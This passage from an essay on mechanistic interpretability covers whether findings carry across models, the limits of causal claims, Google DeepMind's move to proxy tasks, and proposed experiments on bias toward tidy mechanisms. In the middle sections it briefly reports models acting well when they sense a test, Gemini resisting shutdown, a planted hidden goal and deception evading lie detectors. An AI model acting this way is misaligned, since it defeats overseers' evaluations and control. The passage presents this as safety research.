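For instance, an "induction head" helps a model complete "Aunt Sally" by finding what followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. Trott argues that such heads correspond across models in at least the first four ways. They also directly help predict tokens, and researchers didn't define them by an abstract human concept. If these two properties help a finding carry over to other models, a finding about a mechanism for "persuasion" is less likely to do so.

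Trott tested the approach on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. The heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. Their positions varied more than their timing. The result is encouraging, but this was an easy case because the behaviour is very simple, all the models learned from the same data, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

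The line-break studies show why it helps to distinguish these kinds of correspondence. Many open models track the character count, and several do so along a similar curve. But probes read the count best somewhere between layers 3 and 18 in the open models, whereas in Haiku it was already easy to read after the first two layers. It is therefore safer to claim that other models count characters than that they do so in the same layers.

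The kind of evidence also limits what researchers can claim. A February 2026 paper by Joshi and colleagues distinguishes claims that don't generalise from causal claims that go too far, and uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a probe can predict refusals from the model's activity, researchers may say that refusal can be decoded from that activity, but not that the activity causes it. If editing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they may claim an effect on the prompts they tested, but not that it will hold for new attempts to get around the refusal. Showing that an edit would have changed one particular answer doesn't establish what would happen with other prompts.

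Joshi and colleagues say that claims about what would have happened on the same prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers can edit a network and rerun it on the same prompt, but it is hard to know what the edit changed. If every cheerful text in a dataset is about holidays, researchers can't tell from that dataset whether a direction represents cheerfulness or holidays. In Othello, they can flip one disc and leave the others alone. It is much harder to make a reply more persuasive without also changing its length, tone or content.

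### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by "proxy tasks", which give measurable feedback on progress toward a larger goal, such as making advanced AI safe. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presents the change as a move toward work that researchers can test on today's models.

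The team says it changed its approach partly because rapid progress in AI had brought new opportunities and problems, and partly because complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful. But the strongest argument, in its view, is that the new approach seems likely to make a real difference.

The team recommends proxy tasks because researchers can easily fool themselves about their progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately a few features could reproduce a model's activity. The error never reached zero, so it was unclear what a better score meant. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had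 thought to look for.

Simple methods had also done well on real problems. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because it could often tell that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this technique. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. The model always complied once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority.

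The team still sees a place for toy models but holds projects that use them to a higher standard, because findings from artificial settings may not generalise. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly by catching only models that write "I should lie now" and still miss real deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but considers misleading proxies the main risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pursuing a metric crowds out understanding. Its example is a tool that translates a model's activity into ordinary language, which can describe thoughts the model didn't have.

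Practical tasks don't remove the selection effect. Researchers can use a proxy task without knowing the mechanism behind the behaviour, but they still need a known outcome, so they will tend to choose behaviours they can score. It is much easier to check whether a model disabled a shutdown script than whether its advice was wise.

### How to measure the bias

Drawing behaviours at random from real use would be the most direct way to find out how typical tidy mechanisms are. Researchers could sample 200 places in real conversations, spend a fixed amount of time on each, and write down what they expect an intervention to do before trying it. People who don't know the prediction would judge the result, and the researchers would publish all 200 cases. If they succeeded on a quarter of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

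Earlier studies have carried out parts of this design. Ameisen and colleagues used random prompts, but tested only whether their transcoder could reproduce the output, not whether a person could explain it. Lindsey and colleagues did report human insight, on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but those prompts were not a random sample. A computer could also choose the behaviours. Michaud and colleagues automatically grouped a small language model's predictions by the changes in its weights that would improve them, and line breaking was among the top 400 groups. Sampling from such groups would make the choice of behaviours depend less on the researchers' taste.

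A second experiment would vary only the degree of structure. In modular addition, researchers could replace 5%, 20% or 50% of the answers with arbitrary ones, then compare how unified and simple the resulting mechanisms are. The networks would have to perform equally well on their own training data. Otherwise, a regular task might produce a tidier mechanism only because the network had learned it better.

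Shai and colleagues did something similar when they made independent hidden processes depend on each other. Researchers can also make this comparison for interpretability tools. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, all equally common. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts that two types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 3 of these features, while another type recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in the test described earlier, the first two types did slightly better, but no type recovered more than 43%. The effect of structure on apparent order can therefore depend heavily on the tool, so an experiment with only one tool could give the wrong answer.

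The third experiment would hide the answer from the people doing the analysis. Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden goal and had other researchers try to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites this as a proxy task that tests understanding. To measure bias toward tidiness, experimenters would plant orderly mechanisms in half of the networks and disorderly ones in the other half, then ask the analysts which were which. The share of disorderly networks that the analysts described as orderly would measure how often they see structure that isn't there. Casper's second challenge was a small step in this direction, though it involved only one network. It used an irregular rule, and the two researchers who took on the challenge did not report a tidy one.
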